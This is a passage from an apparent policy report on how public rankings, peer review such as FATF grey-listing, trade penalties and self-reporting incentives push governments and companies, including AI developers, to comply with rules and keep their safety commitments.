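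Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the US State Department's annual trafficking report began grading them. In *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017), Kelley used leaked American diplomatic cables to show how governments reacted in private. Officials worried about their country's image and how it compared with its neighbours, and they asked American diplomats how to get a better grade.

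Israel shows how much the form of criticism can matter. Hafner-Burton cites it as a government that carried on despite heavy criticism, including more than two dozen Amnesty news releases in 2000. But after the first trafficking report placed it in the lowest tier, Israel opened a shelter for victims and passed a broad anti-trafficking law, and by 2012 it had reached the top tier. This criticism came from Israel's most important ally, and the government could make the requested changes without giving up a central policy. Domestic campaigners were pressing for the same changes, so they can't all be credited to the report.

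A grade is only useful if people believe it. In 2015 Reuters reported that the State Department's trafficking specialists had disagreed with its diplomats over the ratings of 17 countries and lost 14 of those disputes. That year the department moved Malaysia up from the lowest tier while the United States was negotiating a trade agreement that included Malaysia. American criticism has force with allies because of their ties to the United States, but those ties also give American officials a reason to soften it.

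Passing a law is also easier than stopping traffickers. Hafner-Burton's distinction between reforms on paper and what officials do applies here too. The evidence that grades reduce trafficking is much weaker than the evidence that they lead governments to pass laws against it.

### Cleaner evidence from companies

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers it had fined heavily. Each regional office generally used a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff were likely to get a press release and those fined just below it were not, although their violations were probably very similar.

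In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff to measure how press releases affected other workplaces nearby. After a press release about an employer, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations than those near an employer that had narrowly avoided one. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

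This is much stronger evidence than the studies of states, because the regulator did not choose whom to publicise by guessing who would respond. It also shows that shaming can work mainly on bystanders, in this case nearby employers who had not been named but could see what might happen to them. Johnson's evidence suggests that they mostly worried that their own workers might complain, organise or leave. It probably helped that the press release described official findings, since OSHA had already inspected the workplace and imposed a fine.

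Investors can react too. In June 1989 the US government first published the Toxics Release Inventory, a register in which factories report how much of certain chemicals they release. *Pollution as News* (James Hamilton, 1995) found that listed companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it was published. *Information as Regulation* (Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

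Investors may have cared less about the shame than about future clean-up costs, lawsuits and regulation. If so, the publicity worked only because other institutions could make pollution expensive. The companies also reported their own emissions, so some of the reductions may not have been real, as Fung and colleagues warned.

Water suppliers are a harder test because most customers cannot switch. From the late 1990s, American suppliers had to produce an annual report on water quality that listed any violations, and the larger ones had to mail it to every customer. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Among suppliers that had to mail their reports, total violations fell by 30 to 44 per cent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

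Customers who could not switch suppliers could still complain to managers and local politicians, and the supplier could not keep the report from them. But some of the improvement may not reflect cleaner water. In a later paper with Katrina Jessoe, Bennear and Olmstead found that Massachusetts suppliers took extra water samples in a way that helped them avoid violations. For one group of bacteria, a large supplier broke the rule only if too high a share of its monthly samples tested positive, so extra clean samples could lower that share.

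### What publicity needs in order to work

These cases suggest four conditions. The first is that readers need facts they can compare, such as a fine, a tier or a count of violations. A general complaint about a government's human rights record doesn't show whether the record is worse than a neighbour's or better than last year's. Comparison also gives the target a reason to improve, since readers can see a better grade too.

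To change behaviour, publicity has to identify who is responsible. A press release about one workplace does this well, but a report of torture somewhere in a prison system may let ministers and local police blame each other.

For shaming to work, someone who sees the information must also be able to penalise the company or state. In the company studies, those people were workers, investors and customers, and in the studies of states they were allies and lenders. The audience does not need to be large, because a World Bank official may matter more to a government than a million newspaper readers.

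Finally, the target must be able to fix the problem without giving up more than it is willing to. A factory can put a guard on a machine, and a government can open a shelter. But a ruler who thinks repression keeps him in power will put up with a great deal of criticism to continue it. This probably explains much of the gap between the encouraging results on safety violations and the discouraging ones on political terror.

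### Rankings of AI companies

Several organisations now publish comparisons of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. Between the first edition in December 2024 and the third in December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+, and Meta's from F to D. In the third edition, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people.

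The grades make companies easier to compare, but it is hard to tell whether they changed companies' behaviour. The institute changed its indicators and reviewers between editions. Companies can also raise their scores by answering the institute's questionnaire or publishing a policy they already had. In 2025, developers were also preparing for laws that would make some of these disclosures compulsory, which gave them another reason to publish.

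Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index offers better evidence of a response. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score was 37 in October 2023. For the next edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked developers to submit reports covering the index's indicators. The average rose to 58, and developers disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each, on average.

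So companies did publish information because the researchers scoring them asked for it. But the gain did not last. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 41, and Meta's had fallen from 60 to 31. This is partly because the researchers had made the indicators more demanding and changed the set of companies. Comparing companies within the same edition is more informative. IBM scored 95, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, and xAI's score suggests that a developer can stay near the bottom without losing its place in the market.

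These indexes also measure different things. A company could be completely open about a dangerous model, or keep quiet about a careful safety programme, so a single ranking of "responsible" companies would hide the difference between openness and safety.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries, collects voluntary reports under a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Organisations answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. The common questions make the reports easier to compare, but the OECD does not grade the answers, so anyone who wants to compare all the participants has to read twenty long self-reports.

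In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Within a week OpenAI said it would not take back the shares and began releasing former employees from the agreements.

All four conditions held. The documents were specific, OpenAI was clearly responsible and could easily drop the clause, and the audience included its own researchers, whom rival companies were eager to hire. This resembles Johnson's finding about employers and their workers, and suggests that employees may be a more useful audience for AI safety publicity than customers, most of whom choose a model for its capabilities and price. But this story was about how OpenAI treated its staff, so employees had a personal stake that they may not have in a safety test.

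### Voluntary promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. The companies agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Only a handful had existed before Seoul, but eight of the 20 signatories had not done what they promised.

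In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and said it would finish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI kept releasing models and published its framework in August. The reminder may have helped, but three months is a long delay if publicity was the main reason xAI published.

Google faced similar criticism when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation. It published a short document about three weeks later, after press coverage of the omission. Google said the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Here too, the company could fix the omission with little effort, and critics would have found it harder to get the release delayed.

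Publicity is less effective at holding a company to a promise that has become expensive to keep. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles to remove a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two months later OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge any such change.

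Anthropic's change went further because its promise had been stronger. Since 2023, the company had said it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would continue and determine the pace of development, which could leave the world less safe.

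A pause by one company does reduce risk less if its rivals continue. But those rivals already existed in 2023, and a pledge that lapses whenever a competitor is close gives little protection when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Critics could compare the old and new policies, since both were public, and it was clear who had made the change. But they had no audience that could make breaking the promise worse for Anthropic than keeping it. No regulator could penalise Anthropic for dropping a voluntary pledge. Its main competitors had promised at Seoul to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below their limits, but those promises were voluntary too, so a customer who objected could not switch to a company with a more binding one.

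Criticism of weakened commitments falls mainly on the developers that made the strongest ones, because a company that never made a promise cannot be accused of breaking one. If the criticism hurts, other companies may conclude that they should promise less. A ranking that gives a low score for having no commitment partly corrects for this, if someone the company depends on takes notice of the score.

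## What happens when a failed review costs money or trade?

Critics of AI companies have lacked an audience that could impose a financial cost for a broken promise. The world's banks are such an audience for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which reviews countries' defences against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created FATF in 1989, and FATF's standards are not legally binding. It has about 65 staff in Paris and cannot itself penalise anyone, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022). Yet nine regional bodies have spread its standards to more than 200 economies, and governments work hard to stay off its lists.

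### From evaluation to grey list

FATF sets 40 recommendations. They cover, for example, whether a country treats money laundering as a crime, whether its banks check their customers' identities, and whether officials can find out who owns a company. About once a decade, experts from other countries evaluate each country's record in a process called peer review. They read the country's laws, visit to question officials and banks, and discuss a draft report with the government.

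The evaluators rate the country's laws against each of the 40 recommendations and its results on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. Rating results makes it harder for a government to pass by copying a model law and then ignoring it.

FATF sends a country with poor enough ratings to a special review group. *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, from the anti-corruption research centre U4, lists the thresholds that applied until recently. One was 20 or more failing grades on the 40 recommendations, and another was a "low" rating on at least six of the 11 outcomes. FATF could also refer a country that blocked timely publication of its evaluation.

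The government then normally has a year, called the observation period, to fix the problems. If it makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with it and adds the country to a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. These plans set specific tasks. Under its 2023 plan, for example, Nigeria had to give officials timely access to accurate information on company owners and pass more financial intelligence to investigators.

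Before removing a country from its list, FATF sends a team to check that the reforms are real and likely to last (FATF, 2025). Bulgaria committed to reform in October 2023, and by June 2026 it had completed enough of its plan for FATF to order this visit. Countries typically spend two to five years on the list.

FATF updates its grey list every four months, so a listed government has three chances a year to get off it and is publicly named again each time it stays on. A government that ignores the UN torture committee may not face it again for four years or more. By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories, publicly identified 112 and removed 85 of those after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. A year later it removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa (New Zealand Department of Internal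 Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025).

### Why the cost comes from banks

FATF keeps a separate black list for countries that do not cooperate, such as Iran and North Korea. It asks governments to make their banks apply extra checks or stronger measures to these countries. FATF makes no such request for countries on the grey list (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025). It discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers in those countries.

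Many banks do it anyway, for commercial reasons. A large bank in New York or London holds accounts for smaller foreign banks so that those banks' customers can pay and receive dollars or pounds. If criminal money passes through one of those accounts, the large bank's own regulator may fine it. Once FATF lists a country, the bank's compliance staff have reason to ask for more documents and check each payment more closely. These checks are expensive, and if the bank earns little in that country, closing the accounts is cheaper. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to risk.

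Governments still matter, because banks would have little reason to care about the list if regulators never fined them. Some governments go further. The European Union, for example, requires extra checks on countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows FATF's. But FATF does not have to persuade 200 governments to impose sanctions, and a listed government cannot lobby FATF to lift restrictions that FATF did not order.

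In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, which Zerden reviews, the political scientist Julia Morse argues that a country's own banks pass this pressure on to its government. Local bankers are the first to notice that foreign payments have become slower and more expensive, and they press the finance ministry and central bank for new laws. In one of her cases, FATF moved Thailand to a more serious category in February 2012. Thailand passed a law against terrorist financing a year later, and FATF took it off its lists in June 2013.

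Morse (2019) tested the argument in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* and found that listing significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing. This is better evidence of legal change than the Latin American debates about the torture committee because it covers many more countries.

### How much money does a listed country lose?

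The loss is hard to measure because FATF lists countries for having weak financial controls, and investors may be leaving for the same reason. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the effect of listing from the effect of weak controls. They used data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had listed.

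They started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from data such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. An algorithm picked the variables that best predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that best predicted listing. They then compared listed and unlisted periods, controlling for every variable picked in either step. This reduces the risk of leaving out something that affects both listing and investment, but the algorithm can only choose from measured variables.

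Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. People often quote the figure as a share of annual GDP, but the loss is closer to 1.9 per cent of a year's output for each quarter affected, which is still large.

The estimate also depends on how many quarters around the announcement count as the time of listing. The main result uses three on each side. With one on each side, the estimated loss falls to 4.8 per cent, and with four it rises to 8.2 per cent. Listing periods make up less than 1 per cent of the data, so a few unusual countries could affect the result.

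*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller loss of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. It also found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decision. A sudden drop at that moment is stronger evidence that the decision caused the loss than a gap over several quarters, because a country's financial controls don't get worse on the day of a FATF meeting. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after FATF removed them from its list, probably because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

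Other tests have found no clear loss. Morse estimated that bank inflows fell by about 15 per cent, but missing data left only ten listed countries in her sample. When other researchers included all 47, the estimated fall was about 2 per cent and indistinguishable from zero. They found no clear loss of foreign direct investment or World Bank aid either. One explanation is that banks already consult many overlapping lists and buy detailed profiles of individual clients, so they learn little from FATF's verdict on a whole country.

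Listing probably reduces inflows in some countries, but by much less than the IMF figure suggests. Governments may still reform because they expect a heavy loss, whether or not one would follow. That would explain why the evidence that listing leads to new laws is firmer than the evidence that it reduces inflows. But a threat that depends on exaggerated fear could weaken if finance ministers see other countries listed without much harm.

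### Paper compliance, poor countries and powerful ones

The most damaging objection to FATF is that nobody has shown that its lists reduce crime. Zerden notes that Morse did not test this, and Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not test it either. FATF's 2022 review of its standards found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to make them work. After FATF listed Uganda, the country passed a series of laws and set up a financial intelligence authority, and it left the list in November 2017. FATF listed it again in February 2020 after reviewing its evaluation results. The second listing suggests that FATF rechecks countries after removing them, and that Uganda's first reforms left a lot undone.

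The cost of listing falls mostly on poorer countries. *Greylisted and Red Flags*, by Insight Threat Intelligence, counted 12 African countries on an earlier list and only three places from the "Global North". Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Some of the people harmed, such as families who depend on money from relatives abroad, have no influence over financial regulation.

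Poor countries also find the reforms harder. According to reports cited by U4, Senegal had trouble completing its action plan because it lacked the money and expertise to train staff and because much of its economy runs on cash. Using reviews of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, Federici argues in *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* that such problems are often the reason a system fails, but evaluators treat them as background.

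FATF has accepted part of this criticism. Its *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes older rules that gave priority to countries with at least $5 billion in financial assets. For the new round of evaluations, FATF has doubled that threshold and put more emphasis on rich countries and its own members. It will normally leave the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk, and it will give those that do two years to improve before listing them.

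It is less clear whether FATF spares powerful states. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that member governments have politicised listing. But Morse counted at least 18 official American allies that FATF had listed, and FATF has also listed the United Arab Emirates. The United States has never been on the grey list, although its 2016 evaluation rated it non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership. Its other ratings kept it well short of the thresholds for listing, so its absence isn't proof of favouritism. FATF's treatment of Russia is harder to defend, because it suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put it on either list that year, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

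The deeper inequality is that even a perfectly fair list would frighten small countries more than large ones. An international bank can stop doing business with Uganda and lose little, but it couldn't do the same with the United States.

### Help, trade and access

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines the threat of lost trade with financial help. Its members must report every year how much of each chemical they produce, import and export. They may not trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave governments a commercial reason to join. Developing countries can get money from a fund to replace the chemicals and to collect the data they must report.

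A committee of ten governments handles cases of non-compliance. Another government or the treaty's secretariat can raise a case, and a government can also report that it expects to miss a target. The committee usually starts by agreeing a plan and timetable. If that fails, the members can suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade and receive funding.

In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours admitted that they would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline to stop making the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty's members limited Russia's exports, over its objections, and made international funding for its factories depend on progress. Russia closed its last plants making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 2000, with money from a group of donors led by the World Bank. Russia had a reason to admit the problem because doing so brought help, and the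 threat to its exports gave it a reason to close the plants.

Nearly every member files its figures, but those figures can still be wrong. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell. Scientists discovered the rise by sampling the air, which they could do without anyone's permission or cooperation.

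Under CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, a country can lose trade for not reporting. Each member must file an annual report on its trade in protected animals and plants. If it misses three years in a row without a good reason, the treaty's standing committee can recommend that all other members stop trading those species with it. The suspension ends once the country sends the missing reports.

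Suspending a country's wildlife trade when its reports are overdue is a sensible penalty because it is proportionate and easy to apply and reverse, and because nobody has to argue about whether a report is late. It has little effect on a country with little legal wildlife trade, and a country can avoid it by filing false figures on time. The same rule would suit states that never report to the Committee against Torture, but that committee has no trade to suspend.

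Nuclear safeguards can miss what a government leaves out of its report. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

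The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. Governments that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, generally with 24 hours' notice, and take surface and environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, so a government that is hiding nuclear work can refuse it.

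Since 1992 the main exporters of nuclear technology have generally refused to supply countries that do not put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In 2008, under American pressure, they made an exception for India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exporters that want a large customer or a strategic partner have a strong reason to waive the penalty, much as the United States had reason to be lenient with Malaysia over trafficking.

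### Reports that carry no penalty

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments must file a transparency report every two years on their emissions and progress towards their own targets. The first reports were due by the end of 2024, although small island states and the least developed countries could file when they chose. Experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions. A compliance committee can ask a government why it hasn't filed, but the committee's rules require it to be "non-punitive".

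Fewer than half of the agreement's 195 members met the first deadline, and just over 100 had filed by late 2025. The United States filed a report in December 2024 and left the agreement in January 2026. The second reports are due at the end of 2026 and will give a better idea of whether the members that missed the first deadline were short of staff or uninterested.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 ban on such weapons, agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. For most of the time since, fewer than half have done so, though in 2024 more than 100 of almost 190 members sent a declaration. Many keep theirs private, and no international body checks any of them. The Soviet Union took part from the beginning while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Yeltsin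 admitted only in 1992.

Submission is clearly higher under the Montreal Protocol than under either of these. The penalties don't fully explain this, because the protocol's forms require only a few well-defined numbers and its fund pays poorer members to collect them, while a climate transparency report can run to hundreds of pages. Money and simpler forms might greatly improve reporting under the Paris Agreement, but they would not have stopped the Soviet Union from lying, and only inspections or defectors could have exposed that programme.

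### Certificates for access to AI markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes applying a version of the FATF model to AI. A new international organisation would certify countries, and each government would license and inspect the companies on its own territory. To earn a certificate, a country would need adequate rules and a record of enforcing them.

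Under the plan, participating countries would penalise uncertified countries by banning imports of goods whose production relied on those countries' AI, and could refuse to sell them the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. The plan covers only civilian AI, since governments are unlikely to open military projects to outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews proposals of this kind, recommends audits overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes, with the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

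Certifying countries is practical because an international body would not need direct access to every company's models and could concentrate on whether regulators do their job. But the threat would work only under several conditions, most importantly that the organisation could refuse a certificate to the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. FATF is effective because rich countries' banks act against smaller economies, whereas here the smaller economies would have to give up the best AI systems to punish the countries that make them. A large bloc such as the European Union might manage it, but doing so would considerably hurt its own companies.

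Chips are a more promising source of pressure, because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The countries that control the supply could withhold chips from an uncertified country fairly easily. But those same countries would most need outside review, and they would be tempted to use the certificates against commercial rivals.

The ban on imports would be much harder to enforce. A customs officer can recognise a shipment of CFCs, but can't tell whether an uncertified AI model helped to design a car. Models also cross borders as downloads. The system would need private companies to do what banks do for FATF, most obviously the cloud companies that rent out computing power. They would have to fear penalties at home for serving developers in uncertified countries, as banks do over money laundering. They might then drop customers in poor countries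 altogether, as some banks have, so the plan should include money for those countries to build up their regulators before they are threatened with a ban.

The certifiers would also need to look for activity that a government or company has not declared. A developer could give inspectors full access to its public models while training a more dangerous one in an undeclared data centre, much as Iraq kept its enrichment work out of the buildings that inspectors visited. Records of chip sales and electricity use could help them find such a project without relying on the developer.

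FATF's latest round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take almost six years. An AI certificate that lasted that long would be a poor guide to a country's current developers. The organisation issuing certificates would have to review countries every year or so, and be able to suspend a certificate within weeks if a regulator ignored a serious incident.

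## Why would anyone report honestly against themselves?

Iraq could hide its enrichment work because inspectors visited only the buildings it had declared. Most self-reporting has a similar weakness, since the organisation that knows most about a violation is also the one that would be punished for it. A regulator can try to make reporting a violation better for the organisation than hiding it, and economists have worked out roughly what that requires.

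### What a confession is worth

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the basic calculation. Suppose a regulator detects a violation with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F* when it does. A company that reports itself pays a smaller penalty *r* and avoids the investigation. If the company cares only about its average cost, it will report when *r* ≤ *p* × *F*.

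Suppose a company has broken a safety rule that carries a $10 million fine, and the chance of detection is 20 per cent. Silence costs the company $2 million on average, so it will report if the penalty for doing so is $2 million or less. If reporting only halved the fine to $5 million, the company would still do better to keep quiet. The percentage discount for reporting has to be at least as large as the chance of escaping detection, which here is 80 per cent.

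An 80 per cent discount doesn't weaken deterrence, because a company that reports itself pays for certain what it would otherwise have expected to pay on average. A company that stood to gain $3 million from the violation would commit it under either system, and one that stood to gain $1 million would not.

Self-reporting also saves the regulator some work. Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 100 have broken the rule. Without self-reporting, the regulator inspects a fifth of them at random, or 200. If the 100 violators report themselves, it inspects a fifth of the other 900, or 180. Kaplow and Shavell show that a self-reporting scheme can always match the deterrence of an ordinary one with fewer inspections, although the cost of handling reports can cancel the saving. The regulator still has to inspect some companies, because without inspections *p* would fall to zero and companies would have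 no reason to pay anything.

A company might also admit to something minor to hide something serious. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to impose the largest possible penalty for lying and to inspect companies less often when they admit to more serious violations. Suppose the most a company can pay is $10 million, and the penalty for a reported violation is $2 million if it is serious and $500,000 if it is minor. The regulator should then inspect 20 per cent of companies that report nothing, about 16 per cent of those that report a minor violation and none of those that report a serious one.

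This makes sense, although it looks backwards, because a company that has admitted the worst has nothing left to hide. But the model covers only penalties, and a real regulator would also want to know why a serious failure happened and whether the company had fixed it.

### When silence is rational

Kaplow and Shavell count only official penalties. In practice, a company that reports a serious failure may also lose customers and face lawsuits. Suppose these losses total $4 million for the company in the example, whether it reports the violation or the regulator discovers it. Suppose also that the law adds $5 million to the fine for concealment. The table gives the largest penalty, in millions of dollars, at which the company would still report.

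| Chance of detection | $10m fine only | With $5m for concealment | With $4m reputational cost as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.0 | Will not report |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.3 | Will not report |

At a 20 per cent chance of detection, silence now costs $3.8 million on average, while reporting costs $4 million before any official penalty, so even complete forgiveness would not persuade this company to report. At a 2 per cent chance, the fine and the concealment penalty would have to total at least $196 million for complete forgiveness to persuade it. Kaplow and Shavell treat the violator's wealth as the upper limit on any fine, so a regulator cannot always make up for poor detection with bigger penalties. Legal caps on fines often set a lower limit.

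Companies don't always calculate this well. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports even though the regulator could request a video of it. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some violators underestimate the chance of detection, and that others don't know they have broken a rule. Ignorance is a particular problem with AI models, because a developer that has never tested a model for a dangerous capability has nothing to report. If reports bring only penalties, the developer also has a reason not to run the test. A duty to report therefore works much better when developers are also required to test for dangerous capabilities.

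### Environmental confessions

A safe harbour is a legal promise to reduce or waive penalties for those who report or comply in a stated way. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered one called the Audit Policy. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation by other means, it can still avoid 75 per cent of that part. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

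Companies do use the policy, and EPA built a web portal to process routine disclosures automatically. The agency also offers special terms to new owners who want a "clean start" at a site they have bought. New owners are likely to report honestly because they can blame the previous owner, with little damage to their own reputation.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more likely to be a reporting failure than an excess emission. Internal audits may be better at finding missing paperwork than leaks. But we would also expect this pattern from the table if serious violations expose a company to greater losses from lawsuits and reputational damage. Either way, a large number of disclosures doesn't show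 that a regulator is learning about the worst problems.

Companies that report their own violations may still be more trustworthy than the rest. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less. In an earlier version of the paper, Toffel and Short (2008) found that among sites regulated under the Clean Air Act, only those with clean records clearly improved. Regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of sites with poor records.

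Companies that were already improving may have been more willing to disclose, which is the same selection problem that affects the studies of torture reviews. It matters less here because a regulator deciding where to send inspectors only needs to know which companies are likely to behave well, whether or not disclosure was the cause.

A disclosure can only identify careful companies if it is burdensome to make. Toffel and Short contrast the Audit Policy with WasteWise, an EPA recycling programme that a company could join by filling in a short online form. A careless company could do that as easily as a careful one, so membership did little to distinguish them. Regulators therefore face a trade-off, because every concession that brings in more disclosures makes each one weaker evidence that the company is careful.

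Close supervision makes self-policing more credible. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Companies with poor records were less likely to follow through, and the paper concludes that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. So when regulators reward self-policing with fewer inspections, they could eventually weaken it.

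Whether inspections prompt self-reporting at all is less certain. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that recently inspected sites were more likely to disclose violations, but other research on the Audit Policy found no such link.

### Pilots and near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn TWA's.

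The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received well over 1.5 million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

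NASA analysts read each report, remove identifying details, and send the reporter back a dated slip as proof of filing. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and they have had no other violation in the past five years.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA can also act against a pilot who turns out to be incompetent.

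These terms are close to ideal for someone admitting a mistake. Confidentiality prevents most of the damage to the pilot's reputation, and the FAA waives the penalty. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed the mistake is also safer with the slip than without it. Pilots have a personal reason to report hazards too, because they are on board when one causes a crash.

The system has drawn attention to many specific hazards, such as confusing charts and radio call signs that sound alike. But flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades, so nobody can say how many crashes the reports prevented. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is. If pilots send in twice as many reports about a runway, it may have become more dangerous, or pilots may just have become more likely to report problems there.

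Frontier developers could not rely on anonymity as pilots do. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing the name from a report usually protects its author. A report about a new model with an unusual capability might identify its developer even without the company's name. Developers also compete, and one that describes a failure in detail may help a rival avoid the same failure. They would need some other protection, such as limits on who can read the reports and what readers can do with them.

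### Too many reports

A heavy penalty for not reporting can also produce too many reports. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Előd Takáts modelled banks that must report suspicious transactions to the government. Unlike the $10,000 cash reports, these reports depend on the bank's judgement. The bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is, but the government can fine it only for failing to report one that turns out to involve money laundering.

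Suppose a report costs a bank $50 to file, and the authorities discover one in ten of the laundering transactions it fails to report. With a fine of $100,000, the bank should report any transaction that has at least a 1 in 200 chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 20,000. The bank then reports almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which customers the bank actually suspects.

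Takáts concludes that higher fines can lead to fewer successful investigations. In the United States, banks filed many more reports as fines rose, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits his model, although prosecutors' priorities may also have changed. American institutions now file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year.

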